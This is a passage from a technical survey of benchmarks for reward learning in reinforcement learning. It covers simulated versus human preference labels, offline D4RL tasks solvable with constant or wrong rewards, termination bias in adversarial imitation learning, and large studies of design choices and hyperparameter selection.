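The claimed improvements are easiest to compare with the noise for *Dynamics Aware Rewards*, which adds one of two extra training objectives to PEBBLE's reward model. On Cheetah-run with 1,000 labels from the Oracle, one objective raises the score from 0.87 to 0.93 and the other raises it to 0.90, but the spread is around 0.18. If this spread is a standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06 would require about 140 seeds per group.

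Averaging over the six teachers makes the comparison more precise. PEBBLE's mean is 0.86, against 0.90 and 0.91 with the additions. If each score comes from ten independent runs, as in B-Pref, the larger gain is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is suggestive but could be chance. The first addition doesn't help PrefPPO. The paper lists a mean of 0.72 with and without it, but the six scores with it average 0.70.

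The baseline seems to vary at least as much between papers. In the original PEBBLE paper, the method matched SAC on Cheetah-run with 1,400 labels, a normalised score near 1. In *Dynamics Aware Rewards*, it reached 0.86 with 500 perfect labels and 0.87 with 1,000, so another 400 labels would probably not close the gap. That gap of about 0.13 is twice the largest improvement reported with the Oracle. Training times may have differed between the papers, and chance could explain much of the gap. For the same reasons, a PEBBLE score copied from another paper is not a reliable baseline for a new method.

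### Do simulated teachers predict results with people?

Lee and colleagues designed their teachers to represent human weaknesses but did not fit them to human answers, and they note that any single teacher may not model real behaviour exactly. The Mistake teacher, for example, is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. People presumably make most of their errors on close comparisons, as the Stoc teacher does, and may also combine several weaknesses.

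The best direct comparison of human and synthetic labels is still the one Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, and it has only one human run per task. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels per game often did about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the human labels' weaker results: labelling errors, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of work, which concentrated labels on a few stages of training. B-Pref's simulated teachers cover only the errors. Uneven pace also affected Hopper, a robot task, where progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

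People can also give more useful feedback than a perfect script. In the driving game Enduro, ordinary reinforcement learning rarely learned to overtake. People rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their feedback scored higher than one trained on the true reward. None of B-Pref's scripted teachers could produce this result, because they all compare clips by the rewards within them.

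A simulated teacher also repeats any flaw in the ground-truth reward. Lee and colleagues found that a Walker trained on the handwritten reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. PEBBLE trained it to walk on both legs with 200 labels from the researchers themselves. If the two-legged Walker had scored slightly lower, a benchmark based on return would have rated the more natural gait as worse.

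Using PEBBLE, researchers taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 human labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. This is consistent with PEBBLE's advantage with synthetic labels, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Both teams gave the feedback themselves and showed the results in videos, without reporting a success rate or repeated runs. So there is some evidence that methods that work with simulated teachers also work with people, but hardly any on whether the methods would rank in the same order with both.

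### Six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, extended simulated teachers beyond comparisons. They used ten environments: six MuJoCo robots, B-Pref's Sweep Into task and three driving tasks. A script generated six types of feedback from the ground-truth reward and from expert policies:

- **Ratings** score a segment from 1 to 10 according to its discounted return.
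- **Comparisons** state which of two segments is better and leave out pairs with nearly equal rewards.
- **Demonstrations** show an expert's behaviour, which the reward model learns to prefer to random behaviour.
- **Corrections** show how an expert would have acted from the same starting point, and count only if the expert did better.
- **Descriptions** give the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions.
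- **Descriptive preferences** state which of two such clusters has the higher reward.

Metz and colleagues generated 10,000 items of each type, in five separate data sets, from policies at many stages of training, so the data include both bad and good behaviour. They trained a reward model on each data set and then used PPO to train a policy on the finished reward model. This amounts to a retraining test. Because no policy trains alongside the reward model, the returns avoid the ambiguity in PEBBLE's.

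Even with error-free feedback, the policies did much worse on Swimmer and Ant than policies trained on the ground-truth reward. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the expert. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, and the other types often did as well as comparisons or better.

The success of descriptions is not very surprising, because training on 10,000 clusters, each labelled with its average ground-truth reward, is close to learning the true reward by regression. A person would have to assign a number to a cluster of joint angles and torques, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect. Using the same number of items for each feedback type also doesn't equalize effort, since a correction takes far longer to give than a rating.

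Metz and colleagues found no strong relationship between a reward model's correlation with the ground truth and the return of the policy trained on it. On Ant, the correlation was high but the policy performed poorly. On Humanoid, the correlation was lower, but the policy performed close to the expert, particularly with demonstrations. They conclude that different reward functions can be equally effective.

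The results on Humanoid may have a simpler explanation. In the standard version of the task, an episode ends when the robot falls, and much of the ground-truth return is a bonus for every step it stays up. The robot would therefore learn to stay upright from any learned reward that is mostly positive, even if that reward were otherwise wrong. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for this reason.

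Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the feedback by perturbing the underlying rewards. Wrong comparisons therefore occur mainly between similar segments, which is more realistic than B-Pref's Mistake teacher. (The synthetic labels in the 2017 experiments contained no errors, although Metz and colleagues say that 10% were reversed. The 10% was an assumption about how often people answer at random.) On HalfCheetah, descriptions withstood the added errors better than the other feedback types. Moderate errors sometimes raised the return, especially with corrections, although the reward model fitted the data less well.

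None of this feedback came from people. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to determine how large the errors should be for each feedback type. The results could change the ranking, because some types are more sensitive to noise than others. Averaging the reward models from all six types matched the best single type on HalfCheetah but did no better than the average single type on Walker2d, so combining them didn't remove the need to choose between types.

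## Offline benchmarks and tasks that can be solved with a wrong reward

Metz and colleagues learned their rewards from fixed data sets but still trained their policies in the simulator. In offline learning, the policy doesn't act in the environment until the researcher measures its return, which is useful when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as on a real robot. Training starts from a data set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. A person or a script compares segments of these recordings, and the researcher fits a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model then assigns a reward to every transition, and an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the labelled data.

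An ordinary algorithm may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the data, and offline it cannot try the action to correct the estimate. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or assign low values to anything outside the data. This caution, known as pessimism, can produce a good policy even when the reward is wrong.

### D4RL tasks without their rewards

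Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether popular offline tasks need a reward at all. They trained policies on 17 D4RL data sets with each of three rewards: the true one, a constant equal to the data set's average reward, and zero everywhere. The table shows some of the policies' returns with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of four offline algorithms they tried, averaged over three seeds. A data set's name usually ends with a description of the policy that produced the data, such as "random", "medium" (partly trained) or "expert".

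| Data set | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-Merge | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| Kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5% |
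| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1127.4 | 1045.6 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0% |

Degradation is the gap between the true reward's score and the best score in the other three columns, divided by the gap between the true reward's score and the worst. On Maze2D-umaze, it is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 87%. If one of the other columns beats the true reward, the degradation is 0. Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks (the first five rows) for which they report a degradation of at least 20%. Flow-Merge is a traffic simulation, and in Kitchen-complete a robot arm moves objects in a kitchen.

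HalfCheetah-random is a borderline inclusion, since its degradation is 19.98% before rounding and the stated rule is "over 20%". An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divided the loss by the true reward's return and set the threshold at 25%. The returns were the same, but the degradation on HalfCheetah-random was 539.1% because its true-reward return, 11.0, is close to zero. With the new formula and the old threshold, this task would not have qualified.

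The result also depends on the algorithm. A random policy beat the policy that BEAR trained on the true reward in both Flow-Merge and Maze2D-medium, so neither task would have qualified. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), HalfCheetah-medium-replay would have been an excellent choice, since the return fell from 5602.9 with the true reward to 1145.4 with the average reward and −512.2 with zero reward.

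A degradation of zero can also mean that policy training failed with every reward. On HalfCheetah-expert, AWR earned about 500 regardless of the reward, while BEAR earned 11,329 on the same data with the true reward. BEAR's results are better evidence that expert data make the reward unimportant, because BEAR still earned 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

### Maze2D after 15 comparisons

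Shin and colleagues then learned rewards from preferences on the five tasks. Maze2D is D4RL's ball-in-a-maze task, not the Point Maze with the moving wall. Its data show the ball travelling between random goals, and the reward model must learn which goal is rewarded. A script labelled five random pairs of segments and then one more pair in each of ten rounds, always marking the segment with the higher true return as preferred.

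The algorithm chose these later pairs using an ensemble of seven reward networks. It scored each pair as p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that rated the first segment higher, and selected the pair with the highest score for labeling. A four-to-three split scores 0.245, and unanimous agreement scores 0.

In the smaller maze, a policy trained with 15 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards of a million transitions, but 15 comparisons were not enough in the medium maze. The next table puts these results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. The constant-reward column shows the better of the average-reward and zero-reward returns on the same scale. The learned-reward scores for the smaller maze come from an earlier round, after about ten comparisons.

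| Data set | Constant reward | Learned, random pairs | Learned, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 12.8 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11.5 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Flow-Merge | −72.5 | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80.0 | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 108.0 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Hopper-medium | 103.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

A score of 86.4 on Maze2D-medium is much stronger evidence that the reward model learned something than a score of 98.4 on Hopper-medium-replay, where a constant reward gets 108.0 without any comparisons. HalfCheetah-random is also a weak test, even though it is one of the five selected tasks. A zero reward scores 80.0 there, and a score of 100 corresponds to a return of 11.0, at which the robot hardly moves forward. CQL achieved a return of 3,140.7 from the same data.

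The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is mixed. Shin and colleagues write that this method beat random pairs on all five tasks, but their table shows random pairs ahead on Flow-Merge. In the two mazes, disagreement led by about 15 points on average. With the interquartile mean, which reduces the effect of extreme runs, the lead shrank to 6.7 points in the smaller maze and 0.8 in the medium one, so a few poor runs probably account for much of the average lead. With CQL instead of AWR, random pairs did better in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1.

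Random pairs also did slightly better with human labels. Six people each answered 100 comparisons in the medium maze, and Shin and colleagues trained rewards on 15 answers from each person. The average return was 119.8 with random pairs and 117.3 with pairs chosen by the algorithm, compared to 134.6 with the true reward. They suggest that 100 comparisons per person left the algorithm too few to choose from. However, after they pooled all 600, the two methods did about equally well, at 122.5 and 122.6. Both returns are far above the 34.5 obtained with a zero reward in this maze, so the human answers helped.

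Shin and colleagues also designed tasks whose solutions do not appear in the data. In one, the ball had to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, although no recorded segment contained a full circle. In another, they recorded random movements of a cart with a pole attached and trained a policy to balance the pole. The pole was upright for 23 of 200 steps on average in the data and for 111 under the trained policy, an improvement that copying the data could not produce.

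### Why a wrong reward can be enough

AWR trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(A/β), where A is how much better the rest of the episode went than is usual from that state and β is a chosen constant. If every reward is zero, A is always zero and every weight is 1. AWR then becomes behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation of the data, so expert data produce an expert policy.

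A constant reward other than zero can carry information about the task when episodes vary in length. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so at a reward of 1 per step, a 1,000-step episode earns 1,000 and a 100-step episode earns 100. AWR therefore gives more weight to actions that lead to long episodes, and the policy learns to stay upright. This fits the returns reported by Shin and colleagues, where the average reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper data sets but on only three of the five for HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length.

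A negative constant would favour short episodes instead. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine this constant, so if two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, one could train Hopper to stay up and the other to fall over, depending on how the researcher centres their outputs.

Policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes do much better than the data, so imitation can't fully explain their performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using about 16,000 trained policies and five offline algorithms. They used three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some Hopper data, policies trained on these rewards beat policies trained on the true one.

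Li and colleagues attribute this success with wrong rewards to the combination of a pessimistic algorithm and a helpful bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids states that the data don't cover. Because it accounts for future steps, it also avoids recorded actions that would later lead out of the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. If the data are biased so that all behaviour that stays within them in the long run is good, the policy will behave well under almost any reward.

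The reversed reward shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the reversed rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99, and an upright Hopper gets −0.5 per step, for a discounted return of −50. If the data record a fall as the end of the episode, the return after a fall is 0, so falling is better. But Li and colleagues removed these final transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. The algorithm then has no data on what follows a fall, and a fully pessimistic one assigns it −1 per step forever, a discounted return of −100. Staying upright is then better, even though the reward penalises running. Keeping the final transitions could therefore change the result.

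Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it receives, subject to staying within the data. The policy is therefore close to optimal if every policy that does well on this restricted problem also has a high true return. The proof assumes that the data cover the optimal policy's actions, and it ignores how hard such a policy may be to find. Data can have the required bias in several ways:

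- **Expert data.** If an optimal policy produced the data, staying within them means acting optimally.
- **Length bias.** If longer episodes are also better ones, as when a fall ends the recording, survival leads towards good behaviour.
- **Goals that last.** If the recording treats success as a state that continues forever but cuts off failed attempts, survival means reaching the goal.

The experiments mostly match these conditions. On Hopper and Walker2d data with a strong length bias, the two algorithms with provable pessimism, ATAC and PSPI, generally learned good policies from wrong rewards. The medium-replay data sets mix the behaviour of many policies and have a weaker length bias, and on them wrong rewards usually led to worse results than the true reward. CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d. More varied data can therefore make a task harder to solve with a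 wrong reward, which makes the task a better benchmark but is a disadvantage for someone who has only a wrong reward.

HalfCheetah has no length bias, and except on expert data, wrong rewards there at best roughly matched imitation in most cases. This suggests that degradation on HalfCheetah-medium is also low because AWR gained little from the true reward, which makes the constant reward look good. The return was 4,096 with the true reward and 3,898 with zero reward, which reduces AWR to plain imitation.

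Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each data set had 110 recordings, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise. ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards generally matched or beat imitation, although imitation often beat offline learning with the true reward. B-Pref also uses Meta-World, but it trains policies in the simulator, where they face no comparable pressure to stay within previously recorded data.

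Pessimism also affects what we can infer about a learned reward from offline results. Each result is formally a retraining test. In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, however, the retrained policies failed by seeking out wrongly high rewards in places the comparisons had never covered. Offline algorithms are designed to avoid such places, so a reward model can pass an offline test and still fail when a policy is free to explore. Conversely, if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

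### Later benchmarks with human labels

Later work on offline preferences continued to use D4RL. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the usual reward model, which rates each step from the current state and action alone. Their network also reads the earlier steps of the segment and gives each step a weight, so that a single important moment can decide the comparison. The authors labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per data set themselves. They then trained policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline algorithm, and averaged eight runs. These are the mean scores for groups of four data sets:

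| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 58.79 | 20.16 | 49.35 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84.37 | 62.43 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 74.66 |

The comparison doesn't include a constant reward, which would help in interpreting the locomotion results. On Walker2d-medium-expert, the scores were 107.75 with the true reward, 108.32 with the standard model and 110.13 with the Preference Transformer, so this data set can't separate good rewards from mediocre ones. The Preference Transformer leads the standard model by 21 points on locomotion, but 18 of those points come from Hopper-medium-replay, where the standard model scored 11.56 with a standard deviation of 30.27. A constant reward might have scored higher than that, in which case the preference comparisons did harm. The lead in AntMaze is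 more convincing because it appears on all four data sets.

Kim and colleagues also compared their own labels with scripted ones and found that the two often disagreed. In AntMaze, a person could see that the robot was heading in the right direction when the scripted labels didn't reflect it. On the easier tasks, the standard reward model did better with scripted labels than with human ones. They conclude that tests with scripted labels can be misleading.

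Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, dropped the separate reward model altogether. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. For a fixed policy, Q already determines the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state. If Q is 10, V is 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 8.91 = 1.09. Hejna and Sadigh put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit Q directly to the comparisons. They add a penalty on large implied rewards to stop Q from drifting upwards, since the comparisons don't fix the reward's constant here either.

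The paper reports scores competitive with transformer-based rewards, with fewer parameters and less variation between runs. These results support using the method to get a policy from preferences. But the method fits the reward and the policy together, so its returns don't show whether a new policy could learn from the implied reward. Testing that would require extracting the reward and training a new policy on it separately.

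Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected labels from crowd workers instead of researchers. Their platform accepts five kinds of feedback: overall comparisons, comparisons on separate attributes such as speed and posture, ratings, boxes drawn around important objects, and markers for key moments. They filtered out noisy labels in two rounds and published 30 labelled data sets containing about 15 million steps. They warn that the experimental setup and the number of annotators can change the final performance significantly, so a shared set of labels removes one source of disagreement between papers.

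They report that policies trained on the crowd's labels are competitive with policies trained on hand-designed rewards. How strongly this supports the quality of the labels depends on the data set. The platform supports nine D4RL data sets for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward worked as well as the true reward on several Hopper and HalfCheetah data sets. On such data, noisy labels would look harmless even if the reward model had learned nothing from them. The same doubt applies to the small average gap between results with human and scripted labels in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The gap could be small because human labels are nearly as good as scripted ones, or because the labels barely affect the policy.

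### Constant and random rewards as baselines

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose measuring a data set's bias by training policies on zero, random and reversed rewards, then dividing the best possible return by the worst policy's shortfall from it. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst policy earns 80, the bias is 100 / 20 = 5. With ATAC, the bias was infinite for Hopper-expert and Walker2d-expert because even the worst policy had no shortfall.

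For a paper on reward learning, a more direct figure is the share of the available improvement that the learned reward achieves:

(learned − best wrong reward) / (true − best wrong reward).

On Maze2D-umaze, with the scores from the earlier table, this ratio is (93.5 − 12.8) / (100 − 12.8) = 93%. On HalfCheetah-random with random pairs, it is (96.1 − 80.0) / (100 − 80.0) = 81%, although the original score of 96.1 was the higher of the two. On Hopper-medium-replay the denominator is negative, so the data set can't show any benefit from learning a reward and should be left out. When the denominator is small, the ratio will vary a lot between seeds, so the returns should appear next to it.

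Baselines with constant, random or reversed rewards need the same algorithm, settings and data processing as the learned reward, because changing any of these can change which tasks a wrong reward solves. The baselines need no labels, so one research group could compute them once for each combination of data set and algorithm, and others could reuse the results. A constant reward tests whether the algorithm can succeed by imitating the data or using information from episode length. A random reward adds noise that the algorithm has to ignore. A reversed reward tests whether the algorithm can still solve the task from the data when the reward favors the wrong behavior.

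## Learning from demonstrations on locomotion tasks

A constant reward can also succeed when the policy can act in the simulator, if episodes can end early. This makes it harder to interpret results in imitation learning, where a policy learns to imitate an expert from recorded demonstrations. Most of these methods are tested on the same simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), and papers report the ground-truth return of the training-time policy. Many of the methods also learn a reward, but a high return may be due more to how episodes end, or to how the researcher chose the settings, than to that reward.

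### How early termination reveals the task

Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, and the agent implicitly earns 0 from then on. A constant reward, which contains no information about hopping, therefore favours staying up if it is positive and falling if it is negative, as with the offline data. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for every transition, a policy that stays upright for 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about 100, and one that falls after 20 steps has a return of 18.2, so the agent learns to stay upright. If the reward is −1, the returns are about −100 and −18.2, and the agent learns to fall as fast as it can.

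Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, described this effect in adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL and AIRL. These methods convert D, the discriminator's probability that a transition came from the expert, into a reward. The choice of formula already favours long or short episodes:

| Reward | Sign | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Prolongs episodes |
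| log D | Always negative | Ends episodes early |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | Negative if D is below 0.5 | Ends episodes early at the start of training |

AIRL's formula has this tendency because a discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so D is low for most of what the policy does.

To test the effect of the bias alone, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so that −log(1 − D) gave a constant reward of 0.69 per step. The policy's return was around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's but higher than that of behavioural cloning, which was trained on real demonstrations. Hopper's ground-truth reward includes a bonus of 1 for every upright step, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a robot can get a return near 1,000 by staying upright without moving forward.

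The same formula does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. An imitator moves to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. A well-trained discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and about 0 for the move back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the imitator earns more than the expert by repeating part of the demonstration. On a simulated robot arm that had to handle blocks quickly, a policy trained with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

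### Absorbing states and fixed-length episodes

Kostrikov and colleagues address this problem by also learning a reward for the time after the episode ends. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself. They add this state to both the expert's and the policy's recordings, and mark it with an extra state input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to end up there.

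Suppose the policy in the goal example now matches the expert, so that D = 0.5 on the direct route and in the absorbing state. Every step then gives a reward of 0.69 forever, for a total of 69.3. The detour includes one step with a reward of about 0, which lowers its total to 68.6, so taking it no longer increases the total reward. On Hopper, an expert that never falls never reaches the absorbing state. If D is 0.01 there, log D gives −4.6 for every step after a fall and only −0.69 for every upright step that resembles the expert's, so falling no longer increases the total reward either.

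*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that absorbing states do not handle tasks that can end in several ways. If success and failure lead to the same absorbing state, a high reward for that state also rewards failure. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that absorbing states also turn a task with a finite number of steps into an endless one and require changes to the simulator's code.

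A simpler fix is to make every episode equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. Any constant reward then adds up to the same total whatever the policy does. The seals suite from UC Berkeley provides ready-made tasks of this kind. Its robot tasks continue after a fall and always include the robot's position in the observation (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, *imitation*, 2022). The fixed length affects Hopper, Ant and Walker, since HalfCheetah and Swimmer never ended early. Returns on the seals versions aren't comparable with those on the standard ones, because a fallen robot keeps collecting rewards and penalties until time runs out.

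### Half a million trained agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of design choices in this field in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five tasks use simulated walkers and runners with demonstrations from a SAC policy. The other five use a simulated five-fingered hand that opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. The door and the hammer each have one set of demonstrations from a trained policy and one from people.

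In a first round of over 120,000 agents, they set 57 choices independently at random, then removed the clearly bad options. A second round of over 250,000 agents varied the remaining 43 choices. Each agent's score is its average ground-truth return over ten evaluations during training, which favours methods that learn quickly. For each option, they report the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the best score someone would get from 13 random configurations.

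Their results confirm the effect of termination. In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks, but adding absorbing states removed this advantage. A comparison of the formulas on Hopper without absorbing states would therefore mostly measure the effect of the reward's sign.

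Rescaling the observations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a detail that papers may not mention, often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it helped in some environments and hurt in others. The discount factor was also among the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well in every environment. PPO needed far more simulator steps than SAC and two other algorithms that reuse stored experience. Starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning helped little, because the untrained discriminator soon ruined that policy.

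Orsini and colleagues also studied regularisation, which stops the discriminator from fitting the demonstrations too closely. Excellent results were possible without it on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but it mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks. There, dropout and weight decay, which are standard in other areas of machine learning, did about as well as techniques designed for adversarial training. These comparisons depend on other settings, such as the discriminator's learning rate. Without regularisation, the best rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, so a researcher who kept the usual rate would overestimate the benefit of regularisation.

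Two of the choices come from AIRL. The potential-shaping term made little difference to the score, while the term that makes the discriminator depend on the policy's action probabilities lowered it significantly, mainly because it works badly with SAC. Orsini and colleagues point out that both terms were meant to make the learned reward transferable, which the score doesn't measure. The study trained half a million agents, but it provides no evidence about the quality of the learned rewards because it didn't train new policies on them.

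### Demonstrations from people

Several of the best design choices changed when the demonstrations came from people. AIRL's reward function did best with demonstrations from trained policies, but −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped with most of the demonstrations from trained policies but hurt with human ones.

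Orsini and colleagues suggest that human behaviour is harder to match exactly. A person may pause to think before acting, for example, so the most common action in some states is to do nothing. The two reward formulas penalise mismatches differently. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's formula minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the expert spends 0.1%, that state adds 0.1 × ln(100) = 0.46. If the expert spends only a millionth of its time there, the state adds 1.15, and if the expert never goes there, the penalty is infinite. The formula −log(1 − D) minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can never exceed 0.69 in total, so the penalty for an unavoidable mismatch is limited.

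Yet the human data also differ from the artificial data for reasons that have little to do with human behaviour. People could stop recording when they considered the task done, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. Some human recordings were longer than that, and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. A policy that has to stretch a movement to fill 200 steps cannot copy the recorded actions exactly, which may be why leaving out the actions helped. With only two environments, the study shows that conclusions from artificial demonstrations may not carry over to human ones, but it can't separate the effects of human behaviour from those of the recording procedure.

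### The same tuning budget for every method

When someone proposes a new method, they may spend more effort on its settings than on those of its competitors. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave seven methods the same data and the same budget of 20 tuning trials per environment. All except behavioural cloning train a policy with PPO on a reward derived from the demonstrations:

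- **GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL** use a discriminator. GAIL has AIRL's reward formula here, and FAIRL has a different one.
- **GMMIL** rewards transitions that resemble the expert's and, optionally, penalises those that resemble the policy's own.
- **RED** trains a network on the expert's transitions to predict the output of a second, random network, and gives more reward where the prediction is accurate.
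- **DRIL** gives +1 where several copies of a cloned policy agree on the action and −1 where they don't.

The demonstrations came from a partly trained SAC policy in PyBullet, a free physics simulator, so the returns aren't comparable with MuJoCo's. These are the means and standard deviations over five seeds:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 ± 105 | 787 ± 104 | 1078 ± 326 | 1107 ± 418 |
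| PPO, ground-truth reward | 936 ± 551 | 1299 ± 300 | 1114 ± 332 | 536 ± 246 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 ± 19 | 509 ± 186 | 1006 ± 12 | 220 ± 24 |
| GMMIL | 591 ± 80 | 226 ± 546 | 1193 ± 68 | 645 ± 67 |
| AIRL | 270 ± 59 | 24 ± 511 | 445 ± 205 | 322 ± 210 |
| GAIL | 421 ± 183 | −863 ± 638 | 13 ± 1 | 281 ± 211 |
| FAIRL | 499 ± 95 | −1411 ± 151 | 497 ± 322 | 519 ± 100 |
| RED | 403 ± 164 | −1374 ± 89 | 641 ± 158 | 548 ± 124 |
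| DRIL | 414 ± 109 | −1416 ± 48 | 762 ± 96 | 591 ± 88 |

Arulkumaran and Lillrank rank GMMIL first, describe behavioural cloning as competitive on the simpler robots, and see no clear order among the rest. GMMIL's lead is narrow, though. If we divide each return by that of the demonstrations and average over the four robots, GMMIL gets 0.75 and behavioural cloning 0.72, and each does better on two of them. GMMIL also needed 14.5 GB of memory on Hopper, compared with about 0.4 GB for cloning. Cloning may have benefited from the amount of data, since keeping every twentieth transition out of a million still leaves about 50,000. Orsini and colleagues thinned their demonstrations in the same way but started from only 11 trajectories.

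Termination bias may explain some of the differences. Arulkumaran and Lillrank left out absorbing states because they considered them important mainly for tasks with a goal. RED's reward is always positive. It did moderately well on Hopper and Walker2D, where staying upright helps, but terribly on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early. DRIL and FAIRL showed the same pattern. GAIL's return of 13 on Hopper, with hardly any variation between seeds, suggests the robot fell almost immediately in every run, as a mostly negative reward would teach it to do.

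On Walker2D, PPO reached only half the return of the demonstrations when trained on the ground-truth reward, and did worse than several imitation methods did with learned rewards. A low return on this task is therefore weak evidence against a learned reward. The equal budget of 20 trials per method is also a limitation, because it covers the settings of a simple method more thoroughly than those of a complicated one. In each trial, Arulkumaran and Lillrank judged the settings by the ground-truth return, which a real user of imitation learning could not do.

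### Choosing settings without the ground-truth reward

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested how well hyperparameters can be chosen without the ground-truth reward, because someone who has that reward can train a policy on it directly and doesn't need imitation. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments: the five walkers and runners and four tasks for the five-fingered hand. They compared behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to Kostrikov and colleagues', and PWIL, which rewards the agent for matching the expert's transitions and needs no discriminator.

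For each method and environment, they trained agents with 100 random configurations and five seeds. They then simulated 100 users, each of whom could try 25 of the configurations and had to pick one by some substitute for the true return:

- **Action error** is the average squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the recorded states.
- **State divergence** measures how far the states the agent visits are from those the expert visited, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other.
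- **Novelty** is the error, on the agent's states, of a network trained on the expert's data, and is high in unfamiliar places.
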